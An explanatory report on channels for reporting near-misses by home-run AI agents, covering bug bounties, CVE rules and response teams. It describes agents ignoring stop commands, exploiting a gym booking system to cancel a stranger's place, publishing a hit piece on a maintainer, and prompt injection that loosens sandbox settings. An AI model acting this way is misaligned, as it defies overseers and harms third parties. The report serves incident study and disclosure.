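# Where Independent and Hobbyist Builders of AI Agents Can Report Near-Misses

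## Near-misses, AI agents and the people who build them alone

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as files, email, a web browser or a command line, to pursue a goal over many steps. A near-miss is an event in which an agent's behaviour could have caused serious harm, but chance, a safeguard or a person's intervention prevented it. Aviation and other high-risk industries collect reports of near-misses because they often have the same causes as accidents, and everyone involved survives to describe what happened.

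Many of the people who can observe an agent's near-misses are independent builders ("builders" for short). They install agent software on a home computer, connect it to a model and to their own accounts, and have no safety, legal or security team. Where a builder can usefully report a near-miss depends a good deal on which part of the agent went wrong, since different people control different parts.

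### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and returns text, so by itself it cannot delete a file or send a payment. The agent software is the program that passes the model a goal and a list of tools, reads the reply, runs any tool call in it, adds the result to the conversation and repeats the cycle. Permissions determine which accounts, files and commands the tools can reach, and whether the software must wait for approval before it acts. The operator is the person who sets the goal and grants the permissions, and who may or may not be watching the run. The trace is the record of the run's prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results, if the software saves one.

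OpenClaw, the agent software in three of the four cases below, is a typical example. *11 posts tagged "openclaw"*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes it as an open-source tool that runs on the user's own device and connects to messaging apps, so its owner can text it instructions from a phone. Peter Steinberger wrote the first version in November 2025. The OpenClaw website opens with an offer to clear the user's inbox, send emails, manage a calendar and check in for flights (Fortune, 2026). Standing instructions are kept in plain text files, one of them called SOUL.md, which both the owner and the agent can edit. Owners can also add "skills", small programs written by other users. Researchers at the security firm Bitdefender judged about 17 percent of the skills in a February 2026 sample malicious, according to the *OpenClaw* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue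 of AI failures.

An agent's permissions largely determine how much damage it can do. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) describes the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that an agent is most exposed when it can read private data, communicate with the outside world and take in untrusted content. OpenClaw can do all three. Untrusted content allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or an email and the model treats them as instructions from its owner. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* adds that OpenClaw stored credentials unencrypted, so any other process on the computer could read them.

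### Who can see what happened, and who can change the model

An API model runs on its maker's computers, and the agent software reaches it over the internet, so every prompt and output passes through the maker's systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026), a survey of the field, describes how makers monitor this traffic. Fast automated filters screen inputs and outputs as they arrive, slower and heavier classifiers recheck whatever the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of pooled logs search for patterns that both missed. A maker who finds a problem can retrain the model, add a filter or close an account, and the change reaches every user at once.

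The maker sees the text that the agent software sends, so it learns what happened in a mailbox or a booking system only as far as the tool results describe it. An operator who switches between several makers' models leaves each maker with part of the record, as happened in case C. Automated monitoring also misses many failures even where access is good. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who analysed failures in generative-AI cloud services and found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3 percent of them. Those were commercial services with staff on duty, so the figure does not transfer directly to home agents, but it suggests that monitoring by providers cannot replace reports from people.

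Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and a builder who runs one at home sends nothing back to the company that trained it. That company can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one, and copies of it keep running. Some people rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which can keep logs, but the model's maker still sees nothing. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's AI law, J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang (2026) argue that incident reporting should span the whole supply chain instead of resting on the developer, because open-weight models hinder developers from observing incidents.

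One advantage of a home set-up for investigators is that the builder can keep the exact model file and run the same task again, whereas the maker of an API model may alter or withdraw it at any time. But the builder also holds the only trace, if the software saved one, and others can't ask for it unless they know it exists.

### What counts as an incident

An incident, in the ordinary sense, is an event in which harm occurred. A hazard is a standing condition that could lead to an incident. For example, an agent with permission to pay bills without asking is a hazard even when it behaves perfectly. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone could exploit to break its security. "Flaw" is the broadest term, and covers any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a safety, security or other policy, whether or not an attacker is involved. An agent that ignores an order to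 stop has a flaw, though it may have no vulnerability.

These categories overlap, and one afternoon with an agent can produce several of them. The bodies that collect reports also define "incident" differently. Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions in use and found that most official ones require harm that has already happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definition many others borrow, counts an event only if it directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in much the same way but sets a higher threshold. California's law is a partial exception because one clause covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, but a runaway home assistant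 would fall far short of that.

Independent collectors accept a wider range of events. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and another public repository, AIAAIC, includes events that potentially cause harm. Dixon and Frase, who have proposed a mandatory reporting scheme, use "AI incident" for both incidents and near-misses. Sidhu and colleagues leave the boundary between realised incidents and near-misses as an open problem.

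Mismatched definitions would matter less if someone were collecting near-misses separately. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely do this to detect danger, but found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also found little work on how to support members of the public who report voluntarily, such as those with limited technical knowledge. Both gaps affect independent builders who have a near-miss to report.

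### How many people run agents

Nobody has a good count of independent builders. The largest body of evidence concerns tools. *How are AI Agents used?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), studied 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. The researchers monitored public repositories for software that follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside services to an agent. Over about a year, the number of published tools rose from around 5,000 to 177,000, and download activity rose from 80,000 to 14 million.

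Tools that act on the outside world, rather than only reading or analysing, also grew from 24 to 65 percent of monthly downloads in 16 months. General-purpose tools for open environments such as the web reached half of downloads, and 95 percent of those downloads were of tools that can act. Software development still accounts for 90 percent of downloads, so the typical user is probably a programmer. Few tools handle payments, but the number of tool servers that can execute them grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many of these are for cryptocurrency, where a transfer may be irreversible.

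These download figures can't be converted into a number of people, because one person can download dozens of tools, automated systems download them too, and companies account for an unknown share.

Figures for consumer products mostly count people who have built nothing. Matias and Zhang put the number of users of Muse, an agent service Meta launched in September 2026, at over four million. OpenClaw's users are closer to the independent builders this report concerns, but they are harder to count because they run it on their own machines. The evidence of its popularity is indirect. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, writes that it "exploded in popularity" in early 2026, and one complaint about it on X drew close to 10 million views, though many of those viewers may not use it. Hosted agents therefore have at least millions of users, but the number of independent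 builders is unknown.

These people mostly lack the colleagues and contacts that a company has. A company can ban a product outright, as Meta and other technology firms did with OpenClaw, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*. It can also test an agent on dummy accounts, keep central logs, ask a lawyer whether an event creates liability, and call a named contact at the supplier. A builder at home is the developer, deployer, user and often the victim, and the agent usually has access to their real email. In response to case B, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve what the agent does (ASD, 2026).

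Four cases show what a reporting channel would have to handle. Three are real. An AI safety director, an employee of an AI company and an experienced open-source maintainer made them public, and all three people were unusually well placed to do so. The fourth case is invented, but it is probably closer to an ordinary amateur's near-miss.

### Case A: Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, specializes in getting models to follow instructions. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. She asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her approval. This setup had worked well on a small test inbox.

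Her real inbox was much bigger, and its size triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent software replaces the older part with a shorter summary. The summary left out Yue's instruction to wait. Screenshots that Willison (2026) describes show the agent running commands to move mail to the trash, one of them labeled the "nuclear option" for everything older than February 15 that was not on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told the agent to stop three times, in different words, but it kept running commands. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini to shut it down.

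Fortune reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". But compaction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and that she might have missed one.

Whether this is an incident or a near-miss depends on what happened to the mail. The AI Incident Database's list of cases affecting *OpenClaw users* records that the agent "tried to delete" Yue's emails, which sounds like a near-miss, but the same entry names her as a harmed party. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent started wiping the entire inbox. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach*, an automated entry that combines runaway email deletion with other OpenClaw problems, classes them together as an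 incident with harm to property. But the commands in the screenshots sent mail to the trash, and people can normally recover mail from there for a while. If Yue recovered everything, she had a fright and lost some time. Near-miss is plainly the right word for the part of the inbox she saved by running, but it is arguable for the messages already in the trash.

The flaws in the agent software are clearer than the harm. The software lost a safety instruction when it produced a summary, and it had no stop command that worked from the phone. Both flaws would be worth reporting even if no emails had been moved.

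### Case B: the gym waitlist

Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products, set OpenClaw to book places in popular classes at his Melbourne gym. He ran it with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model available through an API. Bird writes in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that the agent found weaknesses in the interface through which the booking software takes requests. The software did not properly check what each user was allowed to do. The agent could book classes months before they opened and cancel other members' reservations.

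Information Age reports that Bird then asked whether the agent could move him up a waitlist. It replied that it had tested a cancellation on the person in first place, that the cancellation "actually went through", and that Bird had moved from fourth to third. When Bird asked it to put the other person back, it said it could not. The agent later wrote to the software provider about the weakness, but by his own account Bird had to tell it to do so.

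Under the definitions, the missing check is a vulnerability in the booking software, and the agent's willingness to test it on a stranger is a flaw in the agent. The removal is a small incident because somebody lost a place in a queue and did not get it back. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists that gym member among the harmed. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) also classifies the event as an incident, but on the less convincing, machine-written argument that unfair access to gym classes harms a community. The event is also a near-miss because the agent could have cancelled other reservations but did not.

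The facts are open to some dispute. Bird's article describes only what the bot could do to other members' bookings. The claim that it removed someone comes from later press coverage, which quotes the agent's messages. Readers also doubted him because of his job, and the most popular comment in one online discussion advised taking his claims with "a huge grain of salt". If no removal took place, the incident involved a vulnerability and some improper bookings, but no harm to a third person.

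People also disagree about whose failure it was. ASD treats the event as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way its user did not intend. Steinberger told Information Age that any agent software could have done this, and that the latest models from top labs usually refuse. Niusha Shafiabady, an academic the magazine interviewed, blamed OpenClaw's weak guardrails, but blamed the booking system's lack of checks more. A report of case B could reasonably go to any of three companies.

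### Case C: the attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library for Python. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun to propose a small performance improvement. Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code and he had written up that task for beginners to learn on. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent had researched him, and its post of about 1,100 words identified him by name.

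The operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the explanation in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set the agent up as a "social experiment" on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did. The operator supervised it with messages of five to ten words, and when it mentioned comments on its work, usually told it to respond without asking. Its SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right. The operator denied ordering or reading the post, and did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

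Some harm seems to have occurred, which would make this an incident. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post and not his, though this is his own impression of comments about himself. The AI Incident Database records only a *risk* of reputational harm. Damage to a reputation also fits loosely into the OECD's list of harms, perhaps as a violation of rights.

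The dispute over whether the agent did it is harder to settle. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one. As evidence that the agent acted on its own, he cited a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and long posts that appeared too fast for a human to have written. But the operator was anonymous and could have made up the whole explanation, and the only public record of the agent's activity was what it did on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. If the operator ordered or approved the attack, this was harassment by a person using a new tool. The agent's full logs would probably settle the question, but the operator has them. The person who reported case C was the target and had no access to the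 agent.

### Case D: the payment that failed (invented)

Case D is hypothetical. A builder runs an agent at home on an open-weight model to sort household bills and list what is due. The agent has a browser in which the builder once logged in to a payment service. One night the agent opens the payment page, fills in a payee and an amount, and submits the form, though nobody asked for a payment. The login has expired, so the site returns a sign-in page. The agent records an error and goes back to sorting. In the morning the builder reads the trace.

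This is a clear near-miss. No money moved, no one else was harmed, and only luck prevented harm, since the builder didn't know the login would expire that night. The expiring login could also be seen as a safeguard that worked. The definition covers events stopped by either luck or a safeguard, but the two call for different responses. A builder who credits the safeguard may simply log in again, which restores the hazard of an agent that can pay without approval.

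It is also unclear whether case D involves a vulnerability. The model may have misread an ordinary bill as an instruction to pay it, or one of the emails may have contained a hidden command. If there was a hidden command, somebody attacked the builder and is presumably trying the same thing on others. The builder may not be able to tell from the trace which happened. Either way, the event is not an incident under the OECD's and the EU's definitions, but it would count as one under the AI Incident Database's definition, which includes "near harm".

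## Reporting to model makers, software maintainers and the CVE list

Many of the companies and volunteer projects that could fix the cause of a near-miss already accept reports, but they built their channels for security researchers, and most handle vulnerabilities and bad model behavior separately. A builder's near-miss often involves both, or the builder cannot tell which it was, as in case D.

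### What the large model makers accept

OpenAI (2026) has the rules that best fit an agent near-miss. In March 2026 it added a Safety Bug Bounty to its existing bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities. The new program covers abuse and safety problems that do not qualify as vulnerabilities. It accepts reports that an attacker's text hijacked a user's agent and made it do harm or leak private data, or that an OpenAI agent performed forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website. It also accepts reports of any other potentially harmful action by an OpenAI agent if the harm is "plausible and material". That last category does not require an attacker or actual damage, so it covers unprompted bad behaviour and near-misses. The program excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its maker's rules.

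The clause applies to "an agentic OpenAI product", however, and OpenAI's examples are its browser and ChatGPT Agent. If OpenAI reads the clause strictly, it could reject a report from a builder who runs OpenClaw on an OpenAI model through the API, because OpenClaw is someone else's agent. OpenAI may accept other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have a discrete remedy. According to SecurityWeek, the bounty runs on Bugcrowd, a commercial bug bounty platform, and follows the rules of the security bounty with several additions. OpenAI's safety and security teams may pass reports to each other, which helps a reporter who does not know which bounty applies.

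OpenAI also requires that a reported hijacking work at least half the time. A researcher who has built an attack can rerun it to check this, but a builder has often seen the event only once. If a hidden command in an email takes over the agent in 5 percent of runs, twenty repeat runs would have about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of showing the hijacking at least once, and almost no chance of showing it the required ten times. Yet an attacker who sent that email to a thousand people with the same agent would succeed about fifty times.

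Anthropic separates the two kinds of report more sharply. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and directed reporters to its bounty on HackerOne, another commercial platform. The bounty excludes anything to do with "model content and responses", including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to send such safety issues to a separate mailbox, modelbugbounty@anthropic.com, with enough detail to replicate them. Unprompted bad behaviour by an agent running on Claude presumably belongs there too. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but the same policy sets no deadline for the mailbox. Anthropic also runs a bounty for weaknesses in its classifiers, the automated filters around its models.

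The bounty's other conditions are designed for planned tests. Researchers must use a HackerOne email address for any accounts they open and tag their requests with their HackerOne name, and a builder whose agent misbehaved in ordinary use will have done neither. Researchers must also keep a vulnerability confidential until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may disclose it.

Anthropic excludes reports of other software running a file edited by Claude Code, its programming agent, if the user had let Claude Code edit files without asking. It holds the user responsible in that case. It still welcomes reports of Claude Code getting around its permission prompt to run commands, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates because it is working on a general fix.

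Google started a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, although Google still encourages people to report them by other means, mainly its products' feedback tools. However, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys twelve reporting systems and proposes a shared one, reports that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them, sending content violations elsewhere. Both accounts can be right if Google judges an injection by its effect, accepting reports of a hijacked agent that leaks someone's files but not of one that produces rude text. Google's first published table of AI bugs (Google, 2023) similarly excluded the use of an AI product for harm that other tools already made possible.

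In-product feedback is easy to send, but a builder whose home-made agent calls Gemini through the API has no feedback button. The button is also better suited to reporting a bad answer than a bad action, because the evidence of the action is in the agent's trace rather than in a chat window.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing roughly these differences by having AI providers adopt broadly scoped programmes for all flaws. The programmes would borrow from bug bounties and add legal protection for reporters. OpenAI's safety bounty matches part of this proposal.

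### Open-weight models and open-source agents

Makers of open-weight models are harder to reach. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve of the most prominently discussed systems, and none belongs to a company known mainly for open-weight models. A builder can look for a contact address in the model's documentation, or post in the public discussion tab of the model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. The uploader may not read the post, and may only have repackaged someone else's model. Hugging Face helped develop FLARE-AI and has agreed to receive reports through it. It could attach a warning to a model or remove the model from the site, but it couldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

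The usual route for agent software is GitHub's private vulnerability reporting, which each project's maintainers have to switch on. ClawBridge, a small agent project, gives typical instructions, asking reporters to click "Report a vulnerability" in the repository's Security tab instead of opening a public issue. Only the maintainers and the reporter can then see the report. If the maintainers accept it, they can prepare a fix in a private copy of the code, ask GitHub for a CVE identifier and publish an advisory together with the corrected version.

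OpenClaw takes reports through GitHub and at security@openclaw.ai, and pays no bounties. An early 2026 version of its *Security Policy* requires eight items: a title, a severity assessment, the impact, the affected component, technical steps to reproduce the problem, a demonstration of the impact, details of the environment, and advice on how to fix it. Maintainers give low priority to reports without reproduction steps, demonstrated impact and a suggested fix, because they receive so many machine-written reports. Many builders could describe what their agent did, but far fewer could identify the faulty component and suggest a fix.

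That version excluded all prompt injection. Another version of OpenClaw's policy excludes only injection that does not get past a policy, login or sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what commands can touch). The project's *Security trust model*, a page for sorting security reports, keeps the narrower exclusion. The maintainers assume that outsiders can manipulate the model and describe most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They want owners to limit who can talk to the agent and what it can reach, so that a manipulated model can do little damage.

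This is a defensible security policy, since no one knows how to make a language model immune to hidden commands, and a maintainer cannot act on a thousand demonstrations of the same weakness. But it excludes much of what a builder would want to report. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's computer without asking for approval, which the maintainers call "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The older policy also excluded set-ups that face the public internet. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks*, a machine-written entry, records more than 1,800 exposed installations that leaked credentials and other data. If owners misconfigure software that often, the default settings or the instructions probably need improving, whoever is formally at fault.

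A builder can file an ordinary bug report in a project's public issue tracker, after removing private data from the trace. This is probably the best place to report that the software lost a safety instruction when no attacker was involved.

### How a vulnerability gets a CVE identifier

A fix helps only the people who hear about it and install it. The CVE list gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, so that maintainers, owners and scanning tools can all use the same name for it.

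A builder can request a CVE identifier, but only CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can assign one under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25. The programme authorises organisations such as software suppliers, open-source projects, research groups, bounty companies and national response teams to act as CNAs, each for a defined set of products or discoveries. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier.

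If that CNA refuses, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public. For a public flaw, once the CNA has declined or let 72 hours pass, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, another CNA must assign an identifier within a further 72 hours. For a private flaw that the CNA does not consider a vulnerability, the reporter has to open a dispute, and the rules set no such deadline. A builder who has kept the flaw private, as Anthropic and OpenClaw both ask, is therefore in a weaker position than one who posted it on social media.

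The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes "conditions or behaviors" that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Several more specific rules matter for agents:

- CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially when they lead to surprising behaviour. They may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known, and should not count well-documented changes that an authorised user made.
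- They should not count a way around a defence that is imperfect by nature, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in its implementation.
- They should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, which rules out an agent that a builder wrote and never released.
- They should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. If they cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, they should err on the side of assigning one.

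A CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, with details such as its supplier and versions. It must also give the vulnerability's type or cause, preferably from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue, unless the CNA cannot yet determine it. It should list the versions that contain the fix.

Many records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the scorer computes two quantities:

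Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other four values reflect how an attacker reaches the product, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a victim has to do something. If there is no impact, the score is 0. Otherwise, it is the sum of the two quantities, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

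In case B, for example, an attacker reaches the booking software over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), has an ordinary member's login (0.62) and requires no help from a victim (0.85), so exploitability is about 2.84. If altering other people's bookings counts only as a low loss of integrity, impact is 1.41 and the score is 4.3, which is medium. If the scorer rates the loss as high, the score is 6.5. The formula doesn't include the chance that an agent will find and use the vulnerability without being told to, which is what made case B worth reporting.

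NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes CVE records and adds its own analysis. NVD staff can add a severity score, a weakness type and a machine-readable list of affected versions. Scanning tools compare that list with the software on a computer, so a record without it may not trigger a warning on an affected machine. NIST fell badly behind on this analysis in 2024.

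### One OpenClaw vulnerability, from report to patch

CVE-2026-45001 shows what a successful report about an agent has to contain. The flaw was in OpenClaw's gateway, the central program that connects the model, the tools and the owner's messaging apps. The agent can have a tool that changes the gateway's settings, and the software was supposed to stop the model from using it to change the ones that protect the owner. According to the security company Rapid7, versions before 2026.4.20 did not block changes to many of those settings, including the sandbox policy, the login and encryption settings, and the list of outside tool servers.

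An attack would start with a hidden command in something the agent reads. The model follows the command and calls the settings tool to, for instance, loosen the sandbox. The change persists, so later commands run with fewer limits even if the attacker's text never reaches the model again.

Under OpenClaw's narrower exclusion, a reporter who had shown only that a web page could make the model obey it would have received a "no action" reply. The decisive evidence was that the model, once it obeyed, could change settings that the software was supposed to protect. This gave the maintainers a component to examine and a missing check to add, and it gave the CNA the product, range of affected versions and cause that a record needs. Owners can fix this by installing version 2026.4.20 or later. Hidden commands can still fool the model in the new version, but the model can no longer change those settings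 this way.

OpenClaw's published advisories include a less obvious example, which GitLab lists. When one agent session sent a message to another, the software stored it as if the user had written it, so the receiving model could mistake it for the owner's instruction. A builder would see a model obeying the wrong party, but the cause was a missing label, which maintainers can add. Builders have a much better chance of getting a fix if they can trace bad behaviour to something the software did to the model's input.

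### The CVE programme in late 2026

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to run the CVE programme, and for about a day in 2025 the contract seemed about to lapse. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract and that, according to her sources, the money appears to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. The programme's board learned in January 2026 that funding would last well beyond March, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, but even board members know little about the contract's terms. The European Union has launched its own vulnerability database.

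Who should govern the programme is less settled. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning Congress that rigid rules could keep the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). In September, CISA published a white paper on the quality of records. It sets out four dimensions of quality, which *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026) relates to six existing lines of work. Experts interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) were sceptical, partly because CISA had not dealt with software identifiers or released baseline figures for measuring progress.

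Volume is the more immediate problem for someone filing a report. Starks notes that the number of CVEs is surging. Most participants in a survey at a July 30 forum described a large rise in findings and requests, which they attributed to AI (CVE Program, 2026). Robert Hansen, one of the forum's speakers, said that the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number attackers use.

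Some participants described a tenfold rise in reports, along with backlogs in assigning identifiers, publishing records and adding analysis. Volunteer maintainers said automation had done little to reduce their manual work. A CISA official noted that AI tools now find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign an identifier. Abandoned small agent projects will presumably raise the same question. Another speaker, Jerry Gamblin, objected to talk of a catastrophe, because the CVE list exists to name vulnerabilities and its growth partly reflects more organisations reporting what they find. Even if he is right, an amateur's first report will join a long queue of polished reports, which maintainers have learned to distrust.

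### How the four cases fare

A CVE identifier requires an affected product and some breach of security. It does not formally require a fix, but readers of the record can do little without one.

| Case | Product that a record could name | Breach of security | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the inbox | OpenClaw | Doubtful, since no attacker was involved | Keep safety instructions when summarising; add a stop command |
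| B: the booking software | The booking service | Yes | Check what each user may do |
| B: the agent's conduct | Claude Opus 4.6, or OpenClaw, or both | Only in the booking service | Retraining or filters |
| C: the blog post | Unclear, since the operator switched models | No | Different instructions and closer supervision |
| D: a misread bill | The agent software or the model | No, if the owner left it free to pay | Require approval for payments |
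| D: a hidden command | The same | Only if it got past a protection in the software | Approval, and closing any bypass found |

The only clear vulnerability is the missing check in case B, which should be reported to the booking company. The CVE Program forbids CNAs from rejecting a flaw merely because the product is a cloud service. But a CVE identifier would add little, because the company can fix its hosted service for everyone at once and members would have nothing to install. Bird's second report, about an agent willing to test a cancellation on a stranger, could go to Anthropic's model safety mailbox. The OpenClaw maintainers would probably close that report.

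In case A, a determined reporter could argue for a CVE, since Yue had set an explicit policy, the software dropped it, and she was losing access to her mail. But the definition requires exploitation or the violation of a *security* policy, and an owner's request to wait for approval is hard to fit under either. The flaw would look much more like a vulnerability if someone showed that a stranger could force the summary to discard safety instructions by sending very long emails. It would be worth testing this on a dummy account and adding the result to the report.

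Shambaugh, the target in case C, could not fill in most of the required fields. He did not know which model wrote the post and could not rerun the agent. He could report the account to GitHub for harassment, and GitHub could suspend it. Suspension might stop that agent, but another operator could still write the same instructions.

Whether Case D counts as a vulnerability depends on the software's default settings. If the builder turned off an approval step for payments, a CNA should not treat the result as a vulnerability. If the software shipped with the step off and no clear warning, the builder can reasonably argue that the rule on insecure defaults applies, although the maintainers may answer that they documented the default. The maker of the open-weight model could use the trace as an example of what to train against, if it offers an address for such reports.

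### Why behaviour in the weights is hard to name and patch

The agent's behavior in case B came from billions of numerical weights acting together on everything in the conversation at that moment, not from a faulty line of code.

Longpre and colleagues point out that Claude alone comes in several families, versions and modes, and reaches people through a website, an API and other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told them that a useful report must identify the model, the version, the access route and the location, but most reporting systems record only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Open-weight models are even harder to identify, since people publish many altered copies. Under the CVE rules, products that share the vulnerable code get one identifier and others should get separate ones, but the rules leave it unclear whether a retrained copy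 shares the "code" of the original.

Builders may also be unable to reproduce the behaviour, because a model usually chooses each word partly at random and a slightly different inbox can change what it does. Even the builder in case D, who still has the model file, may not see the behaviour again.

An ordinary software patch replaces faulty code with correct code, and a test can confirm the fix. Retraining a model makes a behaviour rarer and may change others. Makers can also add filters, but someone will eventually get past them, and under the rule on imperfect defences a bypass usually doesn't get a CVE. The same rule arguably applies when someone gets past a model's training to resist hidden commands.

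The CVE programme's rules partly support using CVE for AI. CNAs must not base a decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules name artificial intelligence as an example. CVE-2026-45001 shows that a flaw in an AI agent can qualify even when the attack runs through the model. The programme has been working on more specific guidance for some time. Before a 2025 conference on vulnerability handling, an AI working group was drafting its position for the CVE Board. Later Board minutes record a need for precise guidance on what separates vulnerabilities from weaknesses or exploits, along with a plan for case studies. The newer *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models discover. The pilot covers flaws found by AI, so it does not help a builder whose own agent was the problem.

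CNAs may also start treating a practice as a vulnerability once attitudes to it change, as has happened with protocols that send data unencrypted. They might one day do the same for agents that can spend money without asking. For now, individual CNAs decide, and an agent that misbehaves with no attacker and no broken protection will usually not get a CVE identifier.

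## Response teams and government offices that accept reports

When a company does not answer, or when the same flaw affects products from several companies, people who report ordinary software vulnerabilities can turn to a CERT (also called a CSIRT). These teams, often national, receive security reports and coordinate the response. California also takes AI reports from the public, and New York is about to, but under laws written mainly for large developers.

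### How CERT/CC handles a report

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. Reporters use its web platform, VINCE. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, they can expect a response within three days. They can create an account after submitting a report, and they need one to message vendors (the companies or projects that supply the affected products) or follow the report's progress.

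Analysts first try to verify the report and decide whether to help. They may turn down a valid report because it is not severe enough or because they lack time, as CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains. A near-miss that caused no harm could easily be judged not severe enough.

If the analysts accept the report, they contact the vendors privately and start planning a public notice. CERT/CC typically sets an embargo, the period before publication, of 45 days from its first attempt to reach the vendor, or agrees another date with the reporter. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps to develop and test a patch and to warn "downstream" vendors, who build the affected product into their own. If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC alerts the downstream vendors, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway.

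The publication deadline gives the vendor a reason to respond, which a lone reporter can rarely do. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the deadline applies whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish earlier if the flaw is under active attack or the threat is especially serious, and later if the flaw requires a change to an established standard. The notice credits the reporter unless the reporter objects.

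National teams work in much the same way. Luxembourg's CIRCL, for example, guides the reporter through the process, checks the report and notifies whoever is responsible for the product. CIRCL's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* gives that party 60 days by default to provide a remedy.

### A report about five voice-agent companies

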